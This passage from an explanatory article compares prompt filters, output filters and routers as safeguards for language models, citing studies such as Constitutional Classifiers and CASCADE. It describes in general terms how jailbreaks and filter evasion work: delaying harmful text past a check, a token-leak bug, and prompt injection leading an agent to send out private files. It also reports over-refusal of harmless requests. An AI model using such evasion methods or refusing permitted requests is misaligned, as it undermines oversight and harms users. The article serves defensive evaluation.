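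The router's false alarms do much less harm than the filter's. The router redirects 4,940 requests that the fixed model would have handled well, but the second model can still answer them. If the second model declines 3% more harmless requests than the fixed one, about 150 users go without an answer because of the router, compared with the 999 whose good answers the filter blocks.

A service can block fewer good answers by sending flagged requests to the second model instead of blocking them, as Anthropic's fallback does when a classifier fires partway through an answer. In the example, the second model would answer 1,089 requests, and the filter would check those answers too. If the second model fails on half of the 90 requests that the fixed model failed on and on none of the others, about 4.5 more harmful answers get through, for a total of 14.5, but the number of good answers blocked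 falls from 999 to about 10. The estimate of 10 is optimistic, because a topic that sets off a false alarm once will often do so again.

### How much the answer reveals

The invented filter is about as accurate as the best one in a recent experiment. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer 6,000 prompts. Some were ordinary questions, some were openly harmful, and some tried to override the model's instructions. An AI judge marked 3.7% of the 41,944 usable answers as harmful. The researchers then trained five detectors on prompts together with their answers, and tested each one with and without the answer.

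The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. They summarise how often a detector's flags are right as it becomes less strict and catches more harmful answers. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.04.

| Detector | Prompt only | Prompt and answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| WildGuard | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| LAYA | 0.51 | 0.71 |
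| Llama Guard 3 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

When given the answer, Llama Guard caught 88% of harmful answers, and its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the others. LAYA, the best detector with the prompt alone, caught 61% and wrongly flagged about 2.5%. The comparison puts prompt-only checking at some disadvantage, because no detector was trained on prompts alone. Llama Guard scored 0.05 with the prompt alone, probably because it depends on having an answer to read; the other four detectors found useful information in the same prompts.

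A detector that reads only the prompt also gives the same result whichever model will answer. In this experiment, at least one model failed on 509 prompts, but on average only three of the seven failed on each. So a detector that identified exactly these 509 prompts would still be wrong about 57% of the answers it flagged. A failure-predicting router avoids this limit, but Mishra and colleagues did not test one.

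Their counts also allow a comparison between filtering one model's answers and routing prompts perfectly. The safest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the prompts, or about 90. If Llama Guard caught 88% of those, about 11 would remain. A perfect router would have left 18, because all seven models failed on 18 prompts. The imperfect filter would do better because it can also stop failures that all the models share. Unlike the router, though, it would wrongly block about 60 good answers.

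These results come from familiar kinds of prompt. The same AI judge also labelled both the training and test answers, so the detectors may partly have learned patterns specific to that judge. On a sample of 1,050 answers, the judge's labels matched one human annotator's on 95% and the other's on 93%.

A filter doesn't need the whole answer. With only the first 30% of an answer, the detectors reached 85% to 95% of their final scores, and for four of the five, most of that gain came in the first 10%. This makes sense for refusals, which usually begin in the first sentence. Mishra and colleagues did not run a complete system that stops answers early, so they don't report how much harmful text would appear before a stop.

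### The same detector in both places

In another experiment, by contrast, checking the prompt worked better against jailbreaks than checking the answer. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested the WildGuard detector on prompts and then on answers together with their prompts. Checking prompts reduced the success of five jailbreak methods by 79.9% on average, compared with 70.8% for checking answers. But checking prompts also reduced answer quality more on ordinary instructions, lowering a standard measure by 9.6%, compared with 6.8% for checking answers.

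Mishra and colleagues scored detectors on single answers, while Luo and Han counted an attack as successful if any of 5 to 80 tries worked. Luo and Han's method may favour the prompt check, because a prompt check normally gives the same verdict each time an attacker repeats a prompt, while an answer check has a new answer to judge. A filter that independently misses 10% of harmful answers has a 79% chance of missing at least one of 15. Luo and Han did not test this explanation. A prompt check is also counted as stopping an attack even if its verdict is unrelated to the answer the model would have given.

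They also combined checks:

| Checks | Reduction in attack success | Loss of answer quality | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two detectors on the prompt | 86.7% | 9.6% | none |
| Three detectors on the prompt | 94.2% | 9.9% | not given |
| Two on the prompt, two on the answer | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Two on the prompt, a rewritten prompt, three on the answer | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 s |

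Three detectors on the prompt stopped almost as many attacks as two on the prompt and two on the answer. The main advantage of checking both was better answers to ordinary requests.

These attack results come from two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which Luo and Han chose because they are easy to attack. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the combinations that checked both the prompt and the answer still reduced attack success by at least 92%. But they rejected 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, compared with 1.2% for the two prompt detectors.

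### Adding a review of selected answers

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) examined what an answer check adds to a prompt check. Their detector, Jev, answers a developer's yes-or-no question with a probability. They used it to guard Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The simple version blocked every prompt with a harm score of at least 0.5. The tiered version blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or higher and let those below 0.3 through. For scores in between, the model wrote an answer, and Jev reviewed it before release.

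| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Answers reviewed, as a share of all prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0 |
| Prompt filter at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0 |
| Tiers without the review | 6.5% | 1.6% | 0 |
| Tiers with the review | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Prompt filter retuned to 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Tiers retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

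The tiered version's lower over-refusal, seen by comparing the second and fourth rows, comes entirely from blocking fewer prompts at the start. With the tiers held fixed, reviewing answers raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 4.0%. The review stopped 13 answers, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. Raising the prompt filter's threshold alone gave a better result than the original tiers.

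The retuned tiers did slightly better than the retuned prompt filter, but Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose those thresholds on the test prompts. When they tuned on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the tiers and the filter both answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones. The best tiered version in that test did not review any answers.

This is weak evidence against output filters in general. Jev reviewed only 79 answers, and it read each one without the question. An answer about how to choke an opponent looks worse to a reader who doesn't know the question was about judo. The study also counts every answered harmful prompt as a failure, even if the answer is harmless. For example, Jev gave the answer to "Where can I find people to shoot?" a harm score of 0.01. If that answer was about photography, releasing it was correct. One of the researchers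 read 40 answers that the unfiltered model had given to harmful prompts and found that six were safe.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic has tested output filters against much more determined attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The developers wrote a constitution, like the one for Fable 5's biology classifier, used a language model to generate example prompts and answers from it, and trained both classifiers on these examples.

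The output classifier works while the model is writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates

$$p_t = P(\text{the full answer is harmful} \mid \text{its first } t \text{ tokens})$$

and it stops the answer when this estimate passes a threshold. In training, every partial answer gets the label of the complete one, so the classifier learns to recognise an answer that is heading towards harm.

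In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks on an early version of the classifier system, no participant got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. That version refused too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. These figures are for the whole system and don't show how much each classifier contributed.

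The two classifiers worked separately, so neither could recognise an answer that was harmful only in light of the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then repeatedly checks the prompt and the growing answer together. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it extracted at least half of the full detail on more than five of eight questions.

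That is about half the rate, but two cases are very few. If both systems were equally easy to break and each query had an independent chance of succeeding, the new design would do at least this well about one time in four. Some of the improvement may also come from the size of the exchange classifier, which was a larger model than the old output classifier and made the system about 50% more expensive to run. The case for reading both texts together is still convincing, because the meaning of an answer often depends on the question.

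To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter classifier that screened every exchange first and passed only about 10% to the more demanding one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag only leads to a second check. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes as it writes. This version uses one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the older system's overhead of 23.7% is the right starting point, the new overhead is less than 1% of the compute used to run the model.

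The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Even if every flag was a false alarm, a filter with that rate would block only about 50 good answers in the invented service, compared with 999. However, Anthropic's filter looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one that also covered fraud, harassment and self-harm would probably flag much more. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that made the final system answer all the questions in full detail. Outside the bounty programme, experts did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

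### Predicting the unwritten answer

A router could use some of the information in an answer without waiting for one. In *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared a classifier that reads only the request with one that also reads the models' real answers. The classifier that read the answers chose models much better. But using it would require every model to answer every request, so they trained a router to predict what the answers would be like.

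In training, the router gets each request together with the answers of five models and a quality score for each answer. For every model, it computes a list of numbers that should describe that model's answer. It then has two tasks: to predict from these numbers which answers are good, and to reconstruct the answers' text from them. The training minimises the combined error

$$L = L_{\text{route}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{response}}$$

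where λ sets the weight of the reconstruction task. This λ has nothing to do with the one that shrinks predictions towards a model's average. When the router is in use, it computes the lists of numbers but writes no text.

Huang and colleagues tested it on seven benchmarks covering instructions, mathematics and programming. On their scale, choosing a model at random scores 0 and a perfect router scores 100.

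| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Best single model | 13.4 |
| Router that reads only the request, standard classifier | 34.0 |
| Best earlier router | 37.9 |
| Lookahead router | 40.8 |
| All five models answer, and a separate model picks the best | 48.8 |

The "7.7%" gain in the paper's summary is the difference between 37.9 and 40.8 as a percentage of 37.9. The router scored 6.8 points lower without the reconstruction task, so predicting the answers helped. Choosing among finished answers was still clearly better, but the model that chose was also far larger than the router.

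None of the benchmarks measures harm. The method might suit safety because its best version predicts only the first 64 tokens of each answer, and a refusal usually differs from a harmful answer in its first words. Predicting only the opening is a weakness on mathematics, where many models begin by restating the problem and their openings look alike. But the router can't use predicted features to determine whether a model that complies with a harmful request one time in ten will comply this time. Huang and colleagues also warn that if the model scoring the training answers misses harmful or biased ones, the router may learn to prefer them.

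### Choosing the detector

SafeRoute and the triage system by Mo and colleagues choose a detector, not the model that answers. Choosing the wrong detector can let a harmful answer through or block a good one, but no choice of detector can supply a better answer.

In SafeRoute, Lee and colleagues trained the router on examples labelled 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large guard was right, and 0 otherwise. The small guard processes every text first, and the router reads the guard's internal state, which carries some information about whether the guard is likely to be wrong. When they replaced this state with features from a separate text encoder, the router did much worse on new examples. SafeRoute's router therefore has evidence from a first attempt, which a router that picks the answering model lacks.

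Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on the cost of wrong choices:

$$R_{\text{router}} \le R_{\text{perfect}} + M\sqrt{P(\text{wrong choice})}$$

R is the average prediction error, and M is the typical size of the difference between the two guards' errors, with large differences counting more. If the router picks the wrong guard for 4% of texts, R is at most 0.2M higher than it would be with perfect choices. In practice, identifying the texts that needed the large guard was hard. The router's F1 score on this task averaged 0.50 across six test sets, compared with 0.35 for a simple rule that used the large guard whenever the small one was uncertain.

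Using two detectors in sequence doesn't always work as well as it did for Anthropic. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested pairs of detectors on images with text. When a second detector had to confirm the first one's flags, false alarms fell to between 0% and 1.1%, but the pair caught fewer dangerous cases than the first detector alone. When the second detector checked everything the first had let through, it processed 90% to 93% of the traffic, and the pair still did worse than the better detector alone.

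### What an output filter cannot fix

A prompt check runs once, before the answer begins, and can be very fast. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an average of about 42 milliseconds for one such check. An output filter that needs the first third of a 300-token answer must hold back 100 tokens, so if the model writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits two seconds before seeing anything. Without this wait, the user may read the beginning of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

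In Anthropic's first test, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues then discovered that a small software error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. That is roughly a paragraph, which may be enough for the most important step of a dangerous procedure. Mishra and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows when a filter checks the answer could also have the model delay the harmful part until after a check. Checking after every token makes this harder, but it can't take back what the user has already read.

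Each external filter also needs its own run of a detector model, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) notes, and a service pays for answers it then discards. The same paper objects that an attack has already succeeded by the time an output filter reads the response. This is too strong for a chatbot, because a harmful answer that nobody receives does little damage, but the objection is much more serious for agents. If an agent reads hostile instructions on a web page and forwards a user's private files, a filter on its final report is too late. A developer would have to check every action, or at least every one that can't be undone, before the agent carries it out.

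Some harms are also hard to recognise in a finished answer. A filter can't verify the date in "The bridge opened in 1883" without checking a source, and it can miss a user's slowly growing emotional dependence, as a gate can.

Blocking is also a poor response to some failures that a filter does catch. If a model agrees with someone's delusion or answers a person in crisis coldly, the filter can block that answer, but the person still needs a reply, and a standard message may leave them feeling rejected. The service then needs a model that handles such conversations well, and it might as well have sent the request to that model first.
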